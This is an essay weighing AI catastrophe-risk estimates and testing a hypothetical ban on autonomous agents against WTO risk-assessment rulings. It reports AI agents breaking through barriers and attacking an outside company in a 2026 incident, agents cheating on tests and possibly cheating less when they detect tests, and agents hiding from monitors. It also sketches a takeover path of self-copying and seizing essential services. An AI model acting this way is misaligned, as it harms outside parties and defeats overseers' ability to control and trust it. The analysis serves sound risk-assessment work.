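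Before 2026, sceptics could call several steps in the loss-of-control argument speculative. The break-in showed that agents can get around the barriers between them, coordinate in large numbers and attack an outside company without being told to. It also showed a mechanism that does not require agents to hate people or want power for its own sake. Training rewards a model for scoring well, and the agents went to great lengths to find out what would score well.

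The incident is much weaker evidence about the later steps. METR did not find that the agents were trying to take lasting control of anything, and humans stopped them. A catastrophe would require systems that could resist being shut down and had a goal that made resisting worthwhile. One incident is also not enough to estimate how often agents attack outsiders. That would require knowing how many comparable runs passed without trouble, and how closely the conditions of a hacking test resemble ordinary use.

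Rates have been measured for less serious misbehaviour. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The spread suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating, since the model that cheated least is also one of the most capable.

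These are rates per run, in scenarios that Gray Swan chose. A small rate per run can still mean many events, as with apples imported by the hundred million. At 0.8%, a million similar runs would include 8,000 cases of cheating. Nobody has measured what fraction of cheating leads to anything worse. A model's rate might also be low because it detects tests, in which case it could cheat more often in real use.

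### Why the estimates diverge

Much of the disagreement disappears once the figures stand beside their definitions.

| Source | Who answered | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Superforecasters; AI specialists | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38%; 3% (medians) |
| Grace and colleagues | 1,321 AI researchers | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% (median) |
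| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI experts | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous capabilities | Five years | 21.5% (mean) |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts | AI kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (medians) |
| Christiano | One researcher | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |

The Delphi experts' 21.5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% hardly conflict, because the first is for a loss of $100 billion and the second is for extinction, which would be far worse. Christiano's 10% is hard to reconcile with the panel of May and June, even though his figure is for takeover and the panel's is for mass death. Under rapid progress, the panel's median expert gave only a 1% chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2030. Either Christiano expects most takeovers to leave most people alive, at least until 2030,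 or he considers AI far more dangerous than the median expert does.

Some of the disagreement remains when everyone answers the same question. For a study it published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them AI experts worried about the risk and most of the others sceptical superforecasters. They all used the same definition of an existential catastrophe: extinction, or a collapse so severe that, for instance, fewer than a million people remained for at least a million years. The worried participants put the probability of AI causing this by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

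Participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about 1 percentage point. The sides agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as a major fall in population. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI could become that powerful and whether people would adapt in time.

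Estimates remain far apart because there are few comparable events. Forecasters who disagree about an election can look at hundreds of earlier elections. For AI, one person starts from how rarely any technology has killed a large share of humanity, and another from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived. Both comparisons are reasonable, and they lead to estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more before anyone considers the evidence about particular AI systems.

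### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should disregard these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay from July 2024, they consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past accidents, but there are no past AI extinctions to count, and no class of events is similar enough to use instead. An astronomer can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from the laws of physics, but no established theory describes how AI would destroy humanity. The third way is personal judgement, which they consider too weak a basis for policies that restrict what people may do.

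They add that a good record on ordinary questions does not prove skill at predicting very rare events. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose one forecaster habitually gives such events a 1% chance when the true figure is 0.01%. Even after 300 independent events of this kind, the absence of a single disaster would only just begin to count against her:

0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

There will never be 300 independent trials of human extinction. The way a question is asked also affects the answers. The 2022 tournament gave participants seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. In related research, members of the public gave quite different estimates depending on whether they saw percentages or odds, and which examples they saw first.

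Narayanan and Kapoor are right that none of the figures in the table should be treated as a measurement, but it doesn't clearly follow that the figures should be disregarded. A government that does nothing about AI is also relying on a judgement about how likely a catastrophe is, and leaving out the number only makes that judgement harder to criticise. They prefer that governments adopt policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, such as better defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. This approach works for cheap measures with other benefits, but it doesn't settle whether to adopt a costly one, such as a ban on the most advanced systems, which makes sense only if the risk is high enough.

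Their objection is strongest against a bare figure for 2100 and weaker against Carlsmith's separate premises or Anthropic's claims about a particular model, because evidence about some of those can arrive within months. For example, the 141,006 unintended connections to the internet were evidence against Anthropic's claim that it would notice misbehaviour. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor could say that the argument for catastrophe relied almost entirely on speculation. Since the Hugging Face break-in, there has been direct evidence about some of the early steps, though still very little about the last ones.

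A decision may not require a precise probability. *The Economics of p(doom)* asks how high a risk of doom a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster economic growth. If the answer were 1 in 10,000, the choice between the 2022 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and the AI specialists' 3% would not matter, since both are far above that limit. The choice would matter if the limit were 1%, which lies between the two estimates. Someone who shares LeCun's view would put the risk below either limit, so even this approach needs some reason to think that the sceptics' lowest figures are too low.

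## Testing an AI catastrophe assessment against the WTO standard

A panel would probably never apply the SPS test to a restriction on AI, but suppose one did. A country has banned all AI agents, regardless of who makes them, that can work for more than a day without human approval and can reach the internet, because it fears they could permanently escape human control and cause mass deaths. Another country, whose companies sell the agents, brings a complaint. The panel uses the definition of risk assessment for pests and diseases, but replaces the entry, establishment or spread of a pest with a permanent loss of human control.

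The complaining country must first make a case against the assessment. According to the WTO Appellate Body's *Australia Apples* report, New Zealand failed to do so for two of the eight steps in an apple's journey to Australia. Australia still lost because the flaws in the rest of its assessment were serious enough when taken together. A government could therefore defend an AI ban successfully if its assessment had a few weak steps, but not if it had many.

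### Is the risk ascertainable?

The complaining country would first point out that no AI system has ever taken lasting control of anything. Nobody can prove that an agent will never escape control, but the same is true of other software. On this view, the ban rests on theoretical uncertainty, which is not a risk that a government can assess, however worried experts are.

The government would reply by citing events, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 and the hacking of real websites by Anthropic's models during a test. It could also cite a plausible mechanism, which is that training rewards models for scoring well. This evidence suggests harm, rather than merely failing to rule it out. The government could also include risks that arise from human failings, because the WTO Appellate Body's ruling in *EC Hormones* allowed assessors to examine health risks "whatever their precise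 and immediate origin may be". The risk of an agent escaping because a developer skipped a safeguard would therefore qualify.

This evidence should be enough to show that agents can escape control for a while. Permanent loss of control is harder to show, because Japan had to produce evidence for every step between an infected apple and a Japanese tree, and the AI evidence is thinnest for the last steps. The government would have to extrapolate from today's agents to more capable ones. Europe was allowed to extrapolate from laboratory animals to people in the second hormones case, but toxicologists know much about how a rat's body resembles a human one. The equivalent for AI would be evidence that dangerous behaviour persists or grows as systems become more capable. Gray Swan's tests complicate that, because one of the most capable models cheated least.

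A panel could reasonably accept or reject an assessment of the risk of permanent loss of control. The government would have a weaker case if it chose extinction as the outcome, because it would also need evidence that AI systems in control would go on to kill everyone.

### Is there an evaluation of likelihood?

Some of the best-known statements about AI risk would fail the WTO test because they establish at most that a catastrophe is possible, not how likely it is. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025), a law article arguing that governments have a duty to regulate AI, cites a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, more than a third of whom believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Even if all of them had agreed, they would have said only that such a catastrophe could happen. The article also states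 that experts generally agree the risk is "non-zero", but a non-zero risk could be one in two or one in a trillion.

A forecast of 5% states a likelihood. The complaining country would object that the figure is a guess expressed as a percentage, and that an honest assessor would write "unknown" beside the later steps. But under the salmon ruling, an assessor cannot stop at "unknown", and does not need to give a precise figure. The government could give a range, such as one in 100,000 to one in 100 a year.

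Even with a range that wide, the government would have to defend both the upper and lower limits. The lower limit matters more. Critics such as Yann LeCun think the risk is effectively zero, so the government would need to explain why the figure is not one in a billion. Most writing on AI risk is devoted to showing that the probability might be high, with much less on why it could not be tiny.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a regulator who follows the definition must also consider how likely a harm is, not only whether it is possible. The Act does not require a numerical estimate, and it does not give a probability for each use it lists as banned or high-risk. Druzin and colleagues point out that the Act does not directly address human extinction, though it requires that people be able to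 switch certain systems off safely.

### Which system, and which route?

The survey medians for "the risk from AI" cover all future AI and every route to disaster, while the ban covers one kind of agent. Japan similarly gave a single grade to every way fire blight might arrive. Europe's cancer studies had the same weakness. The WTO Appellate Body accepted that they were relevant but found that they were not "sufficiently specific to the case at hand".

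Evidence about one company's agents may not apply to another's. Europe lost on the hormone MGA partly because it relied on MGA's similarity to progesterone without a study of how similar the two were. The agents in Gray Swan's tests cheated at very different rates, so a government that treated all agents alike would need to explain why those differences do not matter to the risk of catastrophe.

The most specific material comes from the companies, in documents such as Anthropic's risk reports, and from METR's reviews of them. A government may rely on someone else's assessment. The WTO Appellate Body mentioned only assessments by other WTO members and international organisations, but it did not present these as a complete list. Anthropic rated the risk from its models "low" or "very low", which makes the argument harder, but a country that accepts almost no risk can still act on a low one.

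But the government would have to choose its own way to convert Anthropic's "very low" into numbers, and justify that choice. A badly chosen conversion was one of the reasons Australia's apple assessment failed. In the Australian table, a "very low" likelihood is anywhere from 0.1% to 5%. Anthropic has never said that its "very low" goes up to 5%, and it would probably object to that reading.

### Does it compare the available measures?

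The government could ban the agents, require independent tests before sale, or allow them only with continuous monitoring and a reliable way to shut them down. The third part of the salmon test requires an estimate of the likelihood of catastrophe under each option. Published forecasts help little with this. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave different probabilities for slow and rapid progress, but not for different laws. Paul Christiano said that the risk of takeover would be significantly higher without precautions that slowed developers down, but he did not distinguish between precautions.

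The government can measure how safeguards affect the earlier steps, even though nobody can test them against a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose that monitoring catches 90% of agents that try to get round a barrier in tests. The complaining country would say that monitoring cuts the risk by 90%. The government could answer that the remaining 10% are not a random sample, since agents that hide well in a test may be the ones most likely to cause serious trouble outside it. Researchers can investigate both arguments, and an assessment that contained them would be much better than Australia's 1996 report on salmon.

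The assessment also needs to check whether a ban would reduce the risk more than licensing would. The original hormones panel complained that Europe had offered no evidence that misuse would be harder to control if hormones were legal under conditions than if they were banned outright. People can download capable AI models and run them on their own machines, so a ban might do less good than licensing if it pushed users from monitored agents to unmonitored ones.

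A government must say how much risk it will accept before its measure can be compared with alternatives. The WTO Appellate Body held in Australia–Salmon that countries have an implicit duty to do this. They need not use numbers, but they must be precise enough for others to tell whether a milder measure would be enough. "As safe as possible" would probably be too vague. If a country is too vague, a panel may infer its level of protection from the measure it actually applies.

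The government would have to apply its chosen level of protection consistently. Under Article 5.5, the WTO Appellate Body treated two situations as comparable if they involved either the same or a similar disease, or similar consequences. If the same test applied to AI, the complaining country could ask why a government that tolerates no chance of mass death from AI agents allows laboratories to make dangerous viruses more infectious. The government would find this question embarrassing, but the complaining country would still have to show that the difference in treatment was arbitrary and led to discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade.

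### Disagreement, and what is wrong with an average

Estimates of AI catastrophe risk differ by factors of a hundred or more, but that would not defeat the government's assessment. According to the WTO Appellate Body, an assessment need not reach a "monolithic conclusion" and can set out the mainstream view alongside divergent ones. Disagreement between qualified scientists who have investigated the issue may indicate that the science is uncertain.

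The complaining country could not win by showing that most AI researchers give low estimates, because a panel may not decide by counting how many experts hold each view. For the same reason, the government probably could not support its assessment by counting the researchers who agree with it, and would still need to give reasons.

Suppose the government wrote only that the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5%. A panel has to check whether the reasoning behind an expert judgement is objective and coherent, but a median of many people's answers has no single line of reasoning to check. Some of the respondents had thought about the question for years and others, presumably, for a minute or two. If the government also quoted the survey's higher median for loss of control alone, it would contradict itself, because the risk from one cause can't be higher than the total risk. A panel could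 spot that without knowing anything about AI.

An average can also be a number that nobody believes. If nine specialists put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth puts it at 50%, the mean is:

(9 × 0.1% + 50%) / 10 = 5.09%

The government might reasonably adopt the tenth specialist's view, if she has investigated the matter and explained her reasoning, or the view of the other nine. It would have trouble explaining why 5% was right.

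The average of many forecasts is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasts, so it is a reasonable choice for a government that has to pick one number. But the evidence for this comes mainly from questions that are resolved within a few years, and using an average doesn't remove the need to publish the reasons behind the high and low forecasts.

A single expert's estimate can also fall short if the expert has not studied the specific risk. The WTO Appellate Body agreed with Europe that the panel had misread Dr Lucier's estimate, but he had not studied residues in treated meat. Christiano is better placed because he has worked on AI safety for years, but his figure of about 10% for the next year comes from an interview. The government would want a published analysis of the chance that people could not control a superintelligence, which is the part of his estimate he supported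 least.

### Is it legitimate science?

A panel asks whether the science is rigorous by the standards of its own field. Some of the work on AI risk can be judged by existing standards, although the complaining country would say that the field has none yet. METR's investigation of the July incident relied on records of what the agents did, and Gray Swan's tests measure how often something happens under set conditions. Computer scientists can check this kind of work with their usual methods. Forecasting researchers score predictions against outcomes, but those scores are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts about 2100 will be.

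Structured arguments such as Joseph Carlsmith's are harder to classify. His six premises are not experimental results, but the hormones ruling did not confine risk assessment to the laboratory, and an argument that separates the steps and gives each a probability arguably qualifies. It could provide the structure of an assessment, but its premises would still need separate evidence, and people sometimes treat the argument itself as that evidence.

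Costa Rica lost partly because several of its sources on avocados did not count as legitimate science, so the government should be selective about its evidence. A few careful studies of AI agents would help it more than a long bibliography that includes open letters.

The panel would have difficulty finding advisers without a stake in the question, as the panel in the second hormones dispute did. Many of the people who know most about AI risk work for AI companies, own shares in them, or have campaigned to restrict them. The panel would also have to be careful about omitting what its advisers told it, because the WTO Appellate Body warned that a panel which leaves out evidence favourable to one side may look biased even when it isn't.

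### If "potential" were enough

The food definition, which asks only about the potential for harm, would make the government's task considerably easier.

The pest definition seems the better model for loss of control. An agent that copies itself from one computer to another resembles a beetle in a crate of timber, in that its arrival and spread may never happen. A chatbot that gives its users bad medical advice is more like a food additive, because people are exposed to it every day and the natural question is what the exposure does to them. A model that teaches someone to make a virus falls between the two.

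Under the food definition, the government would not have to estimate the probability of a permanent loss of control. It would need specific evidence indicating that agents of this kind have a real potential to cause such harm. Dr Guttenplan concluded that oestradiol's potential for harm was clear but that the occurrence of harm was not. A similar conclusion about AI agents would help the government under this definition and hurt it badly under the other definition. The food definition also does not require the government to compare measures, though Article 5.6 would still forbid a ban stricter than necessary.

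Surveys alone would probably fail even so. Europe lost in 1998 under the easier definition, because its studies were too general.

### The estimates in Australia's matrix

Australia's agriculture department, DAFF, still uses the matrix from the apple dispute, which combines a label for likelihood with a label for consequences. DAFF's *Detailed method for a plant import risk analysis* (2026) keeps the same probability ranges but now treats them as only "indicative" when assessors describe likelihood in words. The matrix was designed for pests, so applying it to AI estimates is only an illustration.

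The method considers one year's trade at a time, so the estimates have to become yearly figures first. If the probability over *n* years is *P* and the risk is the same every year, then:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

For 5% over 75 years, this gives 1 − 0.95^(1/75), or about 0.07%. A catastrophe gets the highest rating for consequences, "extreme".

| Estimate | Per year | Likelihood | Risk with extreme consequences |
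|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% over 75 years | 0.005% | Extremely low | Low |
| 5% over 75 years | 0.07% | Extremely low | Low |
| 10% over three years | 3.5% | Very low | Moderate |

The first row is close to the 2022 superforecasters' median for extinction, and the second uses the AI researchers' 5% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The third is milder than Christiano's own view. His figure of about 10% for takeover in a single year would count as a "low" likelihood and a "high" risk.

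All of these exceed what Australia accepts. Under DAFF's *Biosecurity Import Risk Analysis Guidelines* (2026), a risk is acceptable if it is rated "very low" or below, which for extreme consequences means a likelihood of at most one in a million a year. Over 75 years, this adds up to about one in 13,000. Even the 0.01% that *The Economics of p(doom)* gives for the view associated with LeCun would be slightly too high if it covered 75 years. The superforecasters' and the worried researchers' estimates get the same rating, although they differ by a factor of more than ten.

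So a dispute under this matrix would depend on how well the evidence supports an estimate, and hardly at all on whether it is 0.4% or 5%. The complaining country would gain little by arguing only that the probability is small.

The yearly risk need not be constant. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the experts' median forecasts for AI killing a tenth of humanity imply a risk of about 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050 if AI progress is slow, and about 0.2% if it is rapid. Even so, both are far above one in a million.

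The comparison between a year of trade and a year of risk is looser. DAFF counts later damage if this year's imports started it, because a pest may arrive in one year and spread over the next ten. The equivalent for AI would be the chance that agents used this year lead to a catastrophe at any time. The scale of consequences also fits poorly because it stops at damage across Australia, so a pest that devastated several national industries could get the same rating as human extinction. If the scale distinguished them, the acceptable probability of extinction would presumably be even lower than one in a million.

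The complaining country's best use of the matrix would be to ask how much of the risk comes from the agents under the ban. The forecasts are for AI everywhere. If the worldwide risk is 0.07% a year and these agents account for a thousandth of it, their share is:

0.0007 × 0.001 = 0.0000007

That is below one in a million, and Australia would require no safeguards. With the superforecasters' lower figure, the agents would exceed the limit only if they accounted for at least a fiftieth of the total. The case depends on this share, so a government would have to estimate it and not just quote a worldwide forecast.

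### Should extreme stakes lower the bar?

Some writers think that a possible end of humanity justifies acting on weaker evidence. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) defends a mild version of this view, in response to a *Nature* editorial that told people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Price, a philosopher, argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency doctors, for example, accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse. Price suggests that those who want to dismiss the danger from AI should carry the heavier burden of proof.

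Most of this fits the WTO test comfortably. Under Australia's matrix, the acceptable likelihood already falls as the consequences get worse. Price proposes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. Any such limit needs a unit, such as per flight or per year. Airlines make some 36 million flights a year, so that rate still means three or four serious accidents annually. If one in 10 million were a yearly limit for AI, it would be ten times stricter than Australia's limit.

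Price's principle also depends on an estimate of likelihood, because we need one to tell whether a disaster is improbable enough to ignore. He considers the objection that acting on tiny probabilities of huge disasters would rule out almost everything, and answers that the probabilities people give for AI disaster are far from tiny. He responds to the complaint that these probabilities lack an objective basis by pointing out that risk managers constantly work with imprecise and contested expert assessments. An assessor under the SPS Agreement may also use such assessments.

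*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) proposes a separate rule for "ruin", meaning harm that is irreversible and could spread to the whole system. It argues that the essential question in such cases is whether global harm is possible, and that those who propose the activity must show with near-certainty that it is safe. The salmon ruling took the opposite approach, requiring a risk assessment to evaluate the probability of harm because a mere possibility was not enough.

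There are two main arguments for acting on a mere possibility of ruin. One is that small risks add up. Someone who repeatedly takes a one in 10,000 chance of ruin will probably be ruined within about 7,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but likelihood still matters, because with a chance of one in a billion it would take about 700 million attempts. The other argument is that ruin is infinitely bad, so any probability above zero outweighs every finite benefit. But refusing a technology may also carry some tiny chance of ruin, for instance if AI would have helped to stop a pandemic. Both choices would then have infinite expected harm, and the argument would give no reason to prefer either.

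Taleb and colleagues see the danger of forbidding everything, so they try to confine their rule to genuine risks of ruin. They treat natural variation as practically free of such risk because the Earth has survived trillions of variations over billions of years. But that is a judgement about likelihood based on a track record, so they need some evaluation of likelihood to decide which possibilities count, even if they would rather not compute it. The rule would also have consequences outside AI. They use it to call for severe limits on genetically modified crops, and European countries lost a WTO dispute in 2006 because they had no proper risk assessment for their bans on such crops.

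Druzin and colleagues make a more legal argument, that the precautionary principle and the human right to life together oblige governments to regulate AI even though nobody agrees on the probability of extinction. They suggest that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who know most about their own systems. Trade tribunals have been unsympathetic to this sort of argument. The United States and Canada did not share their data on the hormone MGA, and Europe still lost for lack of evidence.

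That result was harsh for hormones and would be harsher for AI, where a few companies hold most of the relevant evidence and outside reviewers often see it only if the companies agree. A panel could soften the rule by being more lenient about gaps that the government tried to fill and could not. Druzin and colleagues accept that precaution does not release governments from their trade obligations. Under the European court rulings they rely on, a government is expected to make a thorough assessment using recent research before it acts, so a duty to regulate need not excuse it from assessing the risk.

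High stakes are a good reason to accept less risk, to spend more on finding out how large it is, and to act provisionally while the evidence is too poor for an assessment. But a government should still have to show more than "it could happen", since it can say that of anything. The drawback of this requirement is that, as Taleb and colleagues warn, evidence of ruin may arrive only with the ruin, and no rule about evidence can protect people from a danger that gives no sign beforehand. AI has given some signs of danger, so the requirement is easier to defend for AI now than it would have been in 2022.

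### What a passable assessment might look like

A government that wanted a fair chance before the panel should start by naming the systems it means to restrict and the outcome it fears. It should choose one outcome, such as permanent loss of control with more than a million deaths, and not slide between that and extinction. Then it needs:

- the steps from ordinary use to that outcome, with the evidence for each;
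- a likelihood for each step and for the whole, per year of use, in defined words or in numbers;
- the share of the risk that comes from the restricted systems;
- the same estimate under each realistic safeguard;
- the experts' separate estimates, their reasons and their financial interests;
- an account of the damage, and a stated level of protection.

Some of Australia's practices are useful here. DAFF publishes draft, provisional and final reports, takes comments, and can bring in a scientific advisory group when a question is very complex or stakeholders disagree too much for the assessors to reach a scientific conclusion. Anyone can ask an independent inspector to review the process.

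The core of the assessment might read like this, with invented figures and findings throughout:

> We consider one year's use in this country of agents that can reach the internet and run for more than a day without approval. The first step is that an agent copies itself to computers its operator does not control. Agents did this in 14 of 20,000 test runs. Ordinary use offers fewer opportunities but involves far more runs, and we estimate a likelihood of 10% to 60%. The second step is that the copies survive every attempt to remove them. In our exercises, security teams removed all the copies within nine days, but future agents may hide better, and we estimate 0.5% to 5%. The third step is that the copies gain lasting control of essential services and over a million people die. No test can show this directly, so we asked nine specialists separately. Seven gave figures between 1% and 10%.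 The other two said less than 0.01%, because people could always cut the power. We did not adopt their figure, since most hospitals we surveyed could not function for more than two days without the networks concerned. Multiplying the three ranges gives an overall likelihood of between 5 and 3,000 in a million a year.

The last line comes from multiplying the three low figures together and then the three high ones. The assessors could then set out what each measure would achieve:

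| Measure | What the assessors assume | Likelihood per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | Use continues as now | 5 to 3,000 in a million |
| Testing and continuous monitoring | Four-fifths of the escapes in step 1 no longer happen | 1 to 600 in a million |
| Ban | 1% of current use continues illegally | 0.05 to 30 in a million |

If the government accepts a risk of no more than one in a million a year, monitoring meets that level only at the very bottom of its estimated range. A ban meets it over roughly half of its range, if each tenfold step counts equally. The government would have to explain why it gives weight to the upper figures. Its case would be easier if it had said in advance that it wanted to be confident of meeting its level, rather than to meet it only on a central estimate.

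The complaining country could object that step 3 rests on seven opinions and a survey of hospitals. It could also argue that illegal use might be 10% instead of 1%, which would make the ban ten times less effective, or that the two dissenters might have a better answer about power cuts than the assessors reported. But each of these objections is about a particular number that the assessment gives reasons for, so a panel could follow it. I expect step 3 would decide the case, as the equivalent step would in almost any honest assessment written today.

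Such a document would also age quickly. Apples changed little during the almost eight years Australia spent on its analysis, but AI changes much faster. One of Anthropic's main grounds for reassurance in the summer of 2025 had weakened a great deal within about a year. An assessment of AI agents would need a review date a few months away, and new tests whenever a much more capable system went on sale.
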